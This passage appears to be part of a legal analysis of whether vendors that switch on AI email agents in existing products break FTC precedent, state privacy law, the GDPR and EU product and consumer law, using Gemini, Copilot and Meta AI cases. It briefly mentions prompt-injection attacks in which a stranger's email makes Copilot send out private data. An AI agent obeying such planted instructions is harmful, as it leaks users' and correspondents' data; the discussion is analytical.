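All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. Facebook expressly denied the allegations, and one commissioner dissented partly because the FTC had let it do so. Each order binds only the company it names, and Gateway's was due to end in September 2024.

The penalties are also weak. The FTC told people who wrote in about Facebook that it could not fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, only for violating an order issued later, and that individuals cannot sue under that section.

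Still, the cases are a good guide to what the FTC will allege. The FTC made much the same unfairness charge against Gateway 19 years before it charged 1Health, and it has done so under both Republican and Democratic chairs, though WilmerHale saw the 1Health charge as part of an expansion of the agency's enforcement.

### The 2024 staff post and what followed

On 13 February 2024, FTC staff applied this reasoning to AI in a post titled *AI (and other) Companies*. They warned companies against adopting looser data practices, such as sharing data with third parties or using it to train AI, and disclosing the change only through a "surreptitious, retroactive" amendment to their terms or privacy policy.

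*Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that AI developers' need for data gives them a strong business reason to loosen old policies. VentureBeat complained that the warning came late.

The post may no longer be on the FTC's website. Gizmodo reported that the agency deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025, most of them published under its previous chair, Lina Khan, and removed more of its writing on AI that October. Deleting a staff post doesn't change the law, because the post never bound anyone. A reviewer should rely on Section 5 and the orders, and treat the post as evidence of what staff thought in 2024.

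The Commission's newer guidance mainly covers the information AI systems give people. Holland & Knight (August 2026), a law firm, described a proposed FTC statement on deception by AI companies. Under the proposal, a company may deceive customers if its system gives inaccurate answers because the company designed it to prioritize other aims over what users reasonably expect. The company can reduce that risk by disclosing the design, but the disclosure must be prominent enough to change people's expectations and can't be hidden in the terms of service.

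If the FTC applied the proposal's disclosure standard to a new mailbox agent, the vendor could not meet it just by editing its terms. The proposal itself does not address which emails an agent may read.

### Access without training

The FTC's cases concerned companies that shared data, exposed it to the public or gave themselves permission to share it. The staff post added the use of data to train AI models. An email agent may do none of these things. It may read the purchasing clerk's messages only to answer the clerk, on the same servers as before, without anyone training a model on them.

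A vendor can argue that adding an agent to its email product isn't a material change. Its computers have always processed the mail to filter spam and make it searchable, and no new person sees the messages. If another company runs the model, that company may not count as a third party. The Facebook order, for example, excluded service providers from its definition of third parties if they used information only for Facebook and at its direction. The user can also turn the agent off, whereas Gateway's customers could not take back addresses that marketers already had.

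Critics can reply that a change is material if people care about it, even if the data never leaves the vendor. The complaints about Gemini in Gmail in November 2025 suggest that some people care a lot. An agent may also create and keep summaries that didn't exist before. The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that a stranger's email could make an agent send out private data, a risk people didn't accept when they agreed to spam filtering.

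The exclusion in the Facebook order is also narrower than it appears, because a service provider could pass information on only to provide "services requested by a user". It is hard to say that a user requested an agent that the vendor turned on by default.

The critics' case is weaker on injury, which the FTC has to show to prove that a practice is unfair. Nobody has reported a victim of the published Copilot attacks, and a regulator may not count unease about software reading one's mail as substantial injury. In Facebook's case, the FTC could point out that prospective employers might learn a user's political views or sexual orientation from information the user had hidden.

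Adding a tool that summarises an open message when the user asks is probably not a material change. The argument for a material change is much stronger when the addition is an agent that searches years of mail, remembers what it finds and can send messages. But the FTC's published cases and the court rulings so far do not settle whether such access is a material change if the vendor does not share the data or train on it.

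Vendors face the clearest risk when they override a user's earlier refusal, as the FTC said Facebook did. Google came close to doing this with its July 2025 change to Gemini on Android. But it has a better defence than Facebook had, because it emailed users beforehand and the setting they had turned off mainly controlled logging.

### Thele v. Google

Two Google users filed *Thele v. Google*, a class action over Gemini's access to users' communications, in federal court in San Jose on 11 November 2025. *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool to Track Users' Private Communications* (Zhou, 2025) reports that they accuse Google of secretly turning Gemini on for everyone in Gmail, Chat and Meet around 10 October, after previously requiring people to opt in. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes their claim that Google uses Gemini to exploit "literally every email and attachment" in an account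 unless the user finds the setting and turns it off.

Their best-known claim is under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law that requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. If it applies, the people who wrote to the account holder must consent too. But section 631 of the state's Penal Code mainly covers reading messages in transit, and section 632 covers eavesdropping on or recording confidential conversations. An agent that searches stored mail when its user asks a question may do neither. An agent that summarises messages as they arrive, or records a meeting, fits these sections more closely.

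Google denied wrongdoing. According to Law360's case page for *Thele v. Google LLC*, Google asked the judge in January 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone accessed their data or that they suffered harm.

Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes her finding that the plaintiffs had not alleged "that their own data has been impacted by Gemini tracking". They also lacked standing to ask for an order against Google, because they could remove any future risk by turning the feature off. MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) reports that she allowed them to amend their complaint.

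Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, reads the ruling as requiring plaintiffs to say what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. That is a fair reading, but the judge didn't decide that default-on access is lawful or that Gmail's users had agreed to it. The ruling also makes such cases hard to bring, because users usually can't see which messages an agent has read. The vendor's logs may show this, but plaintiffs normally get access to them only after a case survives a motion to dismiss.

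The FTC doesn't face the same obstacle when it brings its own complaint, because the unfairness test covers practices that are likely to cause injury, even if they haven't yet done so. It could therefore challenge a default that individual users can't yet challenge in federal court.

MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that the plaintiffs had amended their complaint to accuse Google of turning the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in. If they can show that Google described it as opt-in, their claim will be much like one for deception. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December 2026.

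Holland & Knight lists the case alongside *Khan v. Figma*, a proposed class action against a maker of design software. The plaintiffs allege that Figma changed its terms and then opted customers into letting it train AI on their work. Those allegations fit the FTC's precedents better because they describe a new use of customers' content after a change of terms.

### State rules on new purposes

State privacy laws can restrict a new use of data even if the company broke no promise and nobody can prove an injury. The test is whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. European law has a similar rule, called purpose limitation.

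California Civil Code section 1798.100(a)(1) requires a business to give new notice before using personal information for an additional purpose that is incompatible with those it disclosed. Section 1798.100(c) limits the use of the information to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Under section 7002 of title 11 of the state's regulations, the purpose must also match what the consumer reasonably expected, or be another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which the business collected the information. Otherwise, section 7002(e) requires consent.

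What people reasonably expect depends partly on their relationship with the business, the kind of information, and how clearly the business explained its plans. The regulations give the example of a cloud storage company that uses customers' data to develop a facial recognition service, a purpose only weakly linked to storage. Answering a user's questions about their own mail is much closer to what an email service is for, while building a lasting profile of the user's contacts is further away.

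Section 6-1-1308(4) of the Colorado Revised Statutes requires a company to get consent before it processes personal data for a purpose that is not reasonably necessary to, or compatible with, the purposes it specified. Section 6-1-1303(5) defines consent as a clear, affirmative act and excludes acceptance of broad terms of use. California's definition is similar. If a new purpose requires consent in either state, the vendor can't get it by editing its terms and treating continued use of the product as agreement.

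Colorado's law doesn't protect people acting in a commercial or employment context, so it would not cover the clerk's work mailbox. California's does cover employees, but the vendor of a work mailbox normally processes the mail on the employer's behalf, and the employer is responsible for the purpose of that processing. State officials enforce both laws. Individuals can't sue over a new purpose under either law, though California lets them sue over certain data breaches.

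### Applying the tests to one email agent

Suppose the clerk also has a personal email account. In 2021 the vendor stated in its policy that it would use messages only to deliver, store, search and protect them, and that it would email customers before any material change. In December 2026 the vendor turns on an agent that searches the whole mailbox to answer questions and saves summaries of what it finds. The vendor doesn't train any model on the mail. It edits the policy, writes a blog post and adds an off switch, but doesn't email customers.

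1. **Old promises.** Searching the mail was allowed, but saving summaries of it was not one of the four listed uses. If the vendor began saving them before it edited the policy, the case for deception is strong.
2. **Materiality.** A person choosing where to keep private mail would probably want to know that the vendor now builds a lasting record from it, so the change is probably material.
3. **Promised notice.** If the change is material, the vendor had to email customers. As in Gateway's case, quietly posting a new policy breaks that promise.
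4. **Unfairness.** The agent reads mail from before the change, so the vendor is applying its new policy retroactively. The clerk can't reasonably avoid an agent without knowing about it. But the agent is useful, and the FTC would have to show that substantial injury is at least likely, which is the weakest part of the case.
5. **State law.** Answering questions is probably compatible with providing email. The summaries are less certain, and if they are incompatible, both California and Colorado require consent.

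The vendor would probably lose on its promises, while the outcome on unfairness is uncertain. Changing one fact at a time gives different answers:

| If instead | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The old policy allowed any use that helps provide or personalise the service | The first deception argument mostly disappears; unfairness and state law remain |
| The agent reads only the open message and saves nothing | Probably not a material change |
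| The clerk had turned off a setting that blocked this access | A much stronger case against the vendor, close to Facebook's |
| The vendor emails the clerk and keeps the agent off until the clerk turns it on | Little risk under the FTC's cases, but the clerk's contacts still haven't consented |
| The vendor trains a model on old mail | A new use of the data, which the 2024 post specifically warned about |
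| Another company runs the model | Depends on whether that company may use the mail for anything else |
| Logs show that the agent leaked a particular message | Evidence of injury, for both the FTC and a private lawsuit |
| It is the clerk's work mailbox | The employer's contract matters most, and Colorado's law doesn't apply |

Several of these answers depend on records that a vendor may overwrite when it makes the change, so it should keep dated copies of the old policy, the notice it sent and each user's earlier settings. The Facebook order required the company to keep evidence of users' consent for three years. Gmail users may have stored mail for much longer than that, so a vendor that adds an agent has good reason to keep these records for as long as the agent can read mail from before the change.

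## Judging a change under European, British and other law

In the United States, much depends on what the vendor promised. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits new uses of personal data even if nobody promised anything. Most of its duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The controller is usually the vendor for a personal mailbox, but for the purchasing clerk's work mailbox it is the employer. An employer can therefore break the law just by leaving a vendor's new agent switched on.

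### Whether the new purpose fits the old one

Under Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility. The table applies these factors to two things an agent in the clerk's mailbox might do.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Answering the clerk's questions about old mail | Building lasting profiles of suppliers' staff |
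|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since people keep mail to look things up | Weak |
| Context in which the company got the data | Suppliers expect the clerk to reread their emails | Suppliers don't expect a file on each salesperson |
| Nature of the data | Mostly prices and orders, but some mail mentions illness | The same, plus whatever the agent infers |
| Consequences for the people concerned | A wrong answer, or a leak | A wrong profile could cost someone business |
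| Safeguards | The agent can work without a memory | The profile is useful only if the agent keeps it |

The GDPR doesn't specify how to weigh these factors. On these facts, answering questions is probably compatible with the purpose of running a company mailbox, but profiling people probably isn't. If it isn't, the employer would need the consent of the people it wants to profile, or a specific law that allows the profiling.

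A vendor can argue that an agent serves no new purpose because it only helps the clerk use the mailbox for its original purpose. This argument works well for search but badly as a general defence, because almost any agent would be compatible with a purpose as broad as "helping employees work". The ICO's warning about over-broad purposes applies to such a defence.

*The DPIA* (2026), a DPO Centre newsletter for data protection staff, describes a decision against a company that reused customers' data to develop a platform for profiling travellers. The company had no valid legal basis for the new use and told customers too little about it. The decision didn't concern an agent, but a vendor could easily make the same mistake when it uses years of stored mail for a new product.

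Britain has kept nearly the same test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the factors into a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR and added a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible. The list includes responding to emergencies but not ordinary office assistance.

### Telling people again

Article 13(3) requires a controller to tell people about a new purpose before it starts using their data for it. This duty covers both the clerk and a supplier's salesperson who wrote to the clerk in 2022. Article 14(4) adds a similar duty for data that came from someone other than the person it describes, such as a colleague's phone number in the salesperson's email. A controller can skip individual notices under Article 14 if they would take disproportionate effort, but Article 13 has no such exception.

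An employer could meet much of this duty by updating its privacy notice and linking to it in every employee's email signature, though the link wouldn't reach people who no longer correspond with the company. The employer also doesn't obtain consent by notifying people. If it relies on its legitimate interests instead, the salesperson may object under Article 21, and the employer then needs compelling grounds to continue.

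Asking the clerk for consent would not help much either. Employees can rarely refuse an employer freely, so European regulators usually treat their consent as invalid. The "affirmative express consent" that the FTC required Facebook to obtain would therefore be a weak basis for using an agent in a European workplace.

### Whether the default is the least intrusive

Article 25(2) requires controllers to ensure that, by default, they process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This requirement covers how much data they collect, how far they process it, how long they keep it and who can access it.

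This doesn't ban features that are on by default. It would be circular for a vendor to argue, as it could about least privilege, that an agent meant to answer any question needs all of the mail, because the vendor chose that broad purpose. A clerk who only wants long threads summarised needs the agent to read only the open thread. An employer can therefore turn on summaries and leave mailbox-wide search off until an employee needs it.

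Article 25 binds the controller, while the GDPR's preamble only encourages product makers to design with data protection in mind. If a vendor adds an intrusive default to a product employers already use, the regulator's easiest target is an employer that didn't change it.

### Subprocessors and the risk assessment

Under Article 28(2) of the GDPR, a vendor that processes data for a customer needs the customer's written authorisation to bring in a subprocessor. Most cloud contracts give a general authorisation in advance. The vendor must then tell the customer about each addition or replacement so the customer can object. The GDPR doesn't specify what happens after an objection. Often the customer's only contractual remedy is to stop using the service, which few companies will do over one model provider, so a setting that turns the provider off is more useful to the customer than the right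 to object.

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis that a controller must make before processing likely to put people at high risk. Article 35(7) requires it to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures against them. Under Article 35(11), the controller must review the processing against the assessment at least when the risk changes. An assessment of a mail service that only stored and delivered messages does not cover prompt injection, so the controller needs a new analysis when adding an agent and for some later changes to it.

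A data protection impact assessment can take a lot of work. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot by the Danish finance agency Økonomistyrelsen and the Danish state IT provider Statens It, is 245 pages long. The agencies finished the first version on 1 December 2025 and replaced it 12 weeks later with one that had updated contents and annexes. A small employer can't do this alone, so it will have to start from someone else's assessment and check which of that assessment's assumptions apply.

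### Reading from the user's device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get the user's consent before storing information on a phone or computer, or reading information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. The rule covers any information, personal or not, although people know it as the cookie rule.

An agent that searches mail on the vendor's own servers mostly falls outside the rule. A browser agent that sends the contents of open tabs to a model falls within it, as does one that uploads files from the Documents folder. If the clerk asks for a summary of the page on the screen, the exception plausibly covers reading that page. The exception would be much harder to apply to an agent that the vendor turned on by default and that gathers background information in case the clerk asks something later. Windows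 Recall is harder to classify because its screenshots stay on the device.

Article 5(1) of the same directive protects the confidentiality of communications. It bars anyone but the users from storing or otherwise intercepting messages without the consent of "the users concerned". The plural suggests that both the clerk and the supplier must consent, much as California's wiretapping law requires. Since December 2020 the article has also covered webmail and messaging apps. Lawyers disagree about how far its protection continues once a message has reached the mailbox, and national laws differ.

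### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments whose data part would change the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the member states settled their position in October 2026, and that negotiations on a final text must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own. Ströbele Romero (2026) described Parliament's camps as still far apart that month in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. As of early December 2026, a reviewer therefore still has to apply the existing rules.

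The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states rejected that. The member states want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, and to stop requiring consent for device access that is necessary for a service, for measuring audiences or for security. Critics quoted by Ströbele Romero call the training provision a blanket permission.

Most of this would do little for a company whose agent reads mail without training on it. The Commission's original text went further, since under it a company could have a legitimate interest in operating an AI system as well as in developing one. Even that would give the company only a legal basis for using the data. The company would still have to tell people about the use, limit the data, and separately justify any new purpose that is incompatible with the original one.

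The Commission's proposal also weakens workers' data rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study that Turki reports on in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. An employee who suspects that an agent has summarised their messages for a manager would need to make the same kind of request to find out.

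### A new model provider outside the EU

Suppose the clerk's employer is a Dutch packaging company that already uses an office agent lawfully. The vendor announces that in 30 days it will add a second model provider, whose servers are outside the EU, and turn it on by default. Microsoft did something similar with Anthropic's models in spring 2026.

The purpose probably hasn't changed, because the agent still answers the same questions for the same employer and the new model is only a different means of doing so. The purpose does change if the provider may use the messages for its own ends, such as training, because the provider then becomes a controller in its own right. The employer needs to check the provider's terms for any such use, including any rule that lets the provider keep messages to look for abuse.

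Article 13(3) may not apply if the purpose is the same, but people still have a right to know who receives their data and whether it leaves the EU. If the employer's privacy notice says the data stays in Europe, the notice becomes false on day 30.

The employer can object to the provider under Article 28(2), or turn the AI feature off if there is a switch. Article 25 only modestly supports turning it off, because it doesn't mention where processing happens. The better reason is that the employer hasn't yet assessed the risk.

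*Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor*, a consultant's guide, argues that an impact assessment that omits an active subprocessor is incomplete. That seems right when the omission affects the risk, as it does here, because Anthropic's addition means a new recipient, a new country and perhaps a new retention period. The same consultant's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot* adds that German lawyers, tax advisers and auditors must separately assess whether they would breach section 203 of the Criminal Code, which punishes the disclosure of clients' secrets.

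Sending the data abroad also needs a legal basis under the GDPR's chapter on transfers. One basis is a Commission decision that the country, or a scheme the provider has joined, protects data adequately. Without such a decision, companies usually rely on standard contract clauses and check that local law doesn't undermine them. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Anthropic models and compliance impact in the EU* says that Microsoft's arrangement stores no data outside the EU. This reduces the risk, but the transfer rules apply to processing as well as storage.

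On these facts, the employer should turn the provider off before day 30, finish the assessment, and then try the provider with a small group if there is a good reason to. It should also check for other ways data could leave the EU. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into question* describes "flex routing", a feature, on by default, that can send Copilot requests outside the EU when European servers are busy. An employer that had only blocked Anthropic could still have had its data processed abroad.

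Dr. Datenschutz's *Microsoft 365* advises customers to review their contracts because Microsoft updated its data protection addendum on 1 November 2026. Specialists have raised questions about a new clause on notifications. If the vendor later moves the provider's processing into the EU, as Microsoft is doing with Claude this month, the transfer problem largely disappears, but the employer still has to assess the new subprocessor.

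### What regulators have said about agents

The ICO's report of 8 January 2026 is the best-known statement on agents by a European regulator. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the ICO did not intend the report as guidance or formal regulation. An employer can't defend itself by saying it followed the report.

The ICO's most useful finding is that how a company builds an agent affects how the law applies. The ICO gives three signs of a poorly implemented system: it has no clear purpose, it connects to databases it doesn't need, or nobody can secure its access, monitor it or stop it. The clerk's agent could easily have the first two if the vendor gave it every file in the company on the first day. The ICO also warns that personal assistants concentrate information about a person in one place, and that an agent may infer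 sensitive facts nobody asked for. Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a company needs a specific exception to process data about matters such as health or union membership, so an agent that infers an illness from a run of cancelled meetings could create a new legal problem.

The regulator said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. It also promised to monitor developments throughout 2026 and consult on new guidance about automated decisions. Spain's data protection authority went further in February 2026, publishing long, practical guidance on agents, including their memory and access to internal data.

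Regulators have said much less about how companies may add an agent to an existing product. Large customers have produced the most detailed European work on this.

### The Dutch assessments of Copilot

SURF buys IT services for Dutch universities and schools. SURF and the Dutch government's purchasing office for large suppliers negotiate jointly with Microsoft over privacy. SURF commissioned the consultancy Privacy Company to test the paid education version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The consultants intercepted Copilot's network traffic and asked Microsoft for the data it held about their test users.

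| Assessment | Ratings | SURF's advice |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 4 high risks, 7 groups of smaller ones | Don't use Copilot for now |
| September 2025 | 2 medium, 9 low | Limited use, with many precautions |
| May 2026 | The 2 medium risks remain | Unchanged |

The first assessment found that Microsoft didn't explain what data it collected about people's use of Copilot, and that its answers to requests for that data were incomplete and hard to understand. Privacy-Web's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico's* also reports a concern that Copilot would produce false information about people and that users would trust it too much.

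Microsoft then made changes that it said would benefit all its commercial customers. By September 2025 no high risks were left. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) rated two remaining risks as medium: inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers, and Microsoft's practice of keeping pseudonymised data on Copilot use for 18 months.

PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes a simple test that showed Copilot's inaccuracy. Copilot suggested five recent papers with different titles, all citing the same article, one of ten in SharePoint. The testers also counted 208 types of event that Copilot reported to Microsoft.

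*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) gives Microsoft's reply to the latest assessment. Microsoft says that Copilot supports users and doesn't make decisions for them, so users should check its answers, and employers should make sure users understand this. It also says that it needs the usage data to keep its services secure and working, and that the data includes none of the customer's own content. Relying on users to check answers is reasonable for a draft that someone reads before sending, but less convincing for Copilot's stored summaries, which may affect later answers without anyone checking them.

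These assessments are stronger evidence than a vendor's own, because the testers could inspect the product and weren't selling it. They also show that customers can change a product by negotiating together. A single employer could hardly have done this by objecting under Article 28. But the "low" ratings hold only if an institution takes the recommended measures, which include blocking Copilot's access to Bing. In September 2025, SURF couldn't yet verify some of the improvements Microsoft had promised, and its assessment came before Anthropic became a subprocessor. Neither of the two remaining risks concerns prompt injection, although two of the three published attacks on Copilot came after that assessment.

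The University of Twente began a trial for 250 staff in autumn 2026 despite the remaining risks. The university's security chief said in *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) that many people were already using AI that the university didn't provide, and that it was better to offer a safe version than to hold it back.

### When an update counts as a new product

Under product safety law, unlike data protection law, a maker must show that its product meets the requirements before selling it, and must show this again after a large enough change. The EU now applies this approach to software in two laws, each with its own definition of a "substantial modification".

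The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, including the remote services they depend on to work. A change is a substantial modification if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the intended purpose that the maker assessed. Security fixes and small changes, such as a new menu language, normally don't count. The Act's preamble says that new features typically give attackers more ways in, for example through a new input field whose contents the maker has to check.

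By that reasoning, an agent that can read mail and send messages should usually count. Any incoming email could then set off actions, and David C of the NCSC argues that no maker can reliably check such input. A vendor has a better case that a button for summarising the open message is minor, provided the summary can't load images or send anything.

The dates matter a great deal:

- Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, even in older products.
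- From 11 December 2027, the Act's main requirements apply to new products. A product already on the market stays outside them until its maker substantially modifies it on or after that date.

A vendor that adds an agent to an old desktop mail program in November 2027 therefore doesn't have to meet the Act's main requirements, which would apply if it shipped the same agent a month later. Makers of browsers and operating systems face a stricter procedure than most software makers, and need an outside assessor unless they follow recognised standards. A mail service that people use only through a website probably falls outside the Act. Researchers' discoveries such as ReLeak don't trigger the reporting duty unless a criminal has used them.

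The AI Act's definition is narrower in one respect, because it exempts changes that the provider planned and covered in its first assessment. It also matters only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or evaluate workers. A vendor that adds an agent to a mail program with no previous AI is supplying a new AI system under the Act, not modifying an existing one, and the new system is usually not high-risk.

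An employer can change that by using the agent for a purpose its vendor didn't intend. If the clerk's HR department sets up a general office agent to score applicants from their emails, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. Microsoft's "Workplace Harm" filter, which is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees from their messages, reduces this risk, although Privacy Company wanted customers to have more control over it.

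The AI Act's rules for these uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Omnibus, which lawmakers handled separately from the data part, moves the start to 2 December 2027. A reviewer should therefore rely on the current consolidated text rather than older summaries. A high-risk system already in use on the start date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

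### Meta AI in WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta added a button for its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe. Users hadn't asked for it and couldn't remove it. Meta says the assistant sees only messages people send to it or share with it, so critics had little basis for objecting under rules about reusing old data.

In July 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation under competition law into whether Meta had abused WhatsApp's dominant position by tying its assistant, Meta AI, to the app, which would bring the assistant users it hadn't won on merit. In October Meta announced new terms that barred companies whose main product is an AI chatbot from WhatsApp's business interface. The authority widened its case, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms during the investigation.

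That month, the European Commission opened its own case about the terms, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures. Meta responded in March by offering to readmit rival chatbots for a year for a fee.

These steps protected other chatbot makers and came quickly by the standards of competition law. But by that point they hadn't given users who didn't want an assistant in a messaging app a way to remove the button, and they left open whether adding it was unlawful.

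### Copilot in Microsoft 365 plans

Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft in October 2025 over what the company told subscribers when it added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans. The annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179 (Neilson, 2025, *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*).

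According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers with automatic renewal that they could accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. It didn't mention the "Classic" plan, which kept the old features and price without Copilot. Customers saw that plan only if they began to cancel.

iTnews reported in *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* that Microsoft soon apologised and offered refunds. As of early December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on the ACCC's case. In November, Carolino (2026) reported in *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* that Microsoft had won a separate case, which concerned one man's complaint about three emails.

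The law firm note by Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung puts the maximum penalty at A$50 million or, if greater, an amount that can reach three times the benefit Microsoft gained. If all 2.7 million customers paid the increase for one year, Microsoft received an extra A$108 million to A$135 million, and three times that is A$324 million to A$405 million. The real benefit would be smaller, because some customers cancelled or switched and others would have paid for Copilot willingly.

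Britain's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a similar investigation in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). Both regulators need to show only that Microsoft misled people about their choices, not that Copilot reads too much.

EU consumer law has a rule that applies more directly to changes in existing products. Under Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, a company may change a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. The company must also tell consumers clearly about the change and charge nothing extra for it. If the change harms their use of the service more than slightly, consumers can end the contract without charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged version. The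 directive also covers many services that people get in exchange for their data instead of money. To end the contract, a consumer would still have to argue that an agent makes the service worse, which is easier if the agent replaces a privacy setting, as with Amazon's Echo, than if it only adds a button.

### Comparing what each law can do

| Law | What an authority or court can order | What it misses |
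|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Stop the processing; fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover; compensation | Trade secrets; a vendor's design choices when its customer is the controller |
| ePrivacy Directive | Depends on the country, usually fines | Most data already on the vendor's servers |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Repair, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Many web-only services; whether anyone agreed to the agent |
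| AI Act, high-risk rules | Repair or withdrawal; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Most office agents |
| Competition law | Access for rivals, separation of products, fines of up to 10% of turnover | Vendors without market power; harm that doesn't affect competition |
| Consumer law | Refunds, penalties, corrected information | Most large business customers; people who write to the customer |

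The GDPR is the only one of these laws that deals directly with whether an agent may read old mail. It also gives individuals a better chance of compensation than the plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* have had so far. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that people can claim compensation for non-material damage, such as distress, even if it was not serious, but they must prove damage as well as a breach.

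The Cyber Resilience Act will be better suited to prompt injection than the GDPR, because it makes the company that built the agent responsible for securing it. Until the Act applies in full in December 2027, an employer whose agent leaks personal data has to defend its own security measures under the GDPR, even if only the vendor could have prevented the leak.

A supplier whose prices leak from the clerk's mailbox has the weakest legal position. The GDPR protects the name of the salesperson who sent the price list but generally not the prices. Consumer law doesn't help because the supplier isn't the vendor's customer. The supplier would have to rely on trade secret law or a confidentiality agreement with the clerk's employer. A supplier can ask for a contract clause saying whether agents may process its documents and which companies may run those agents.
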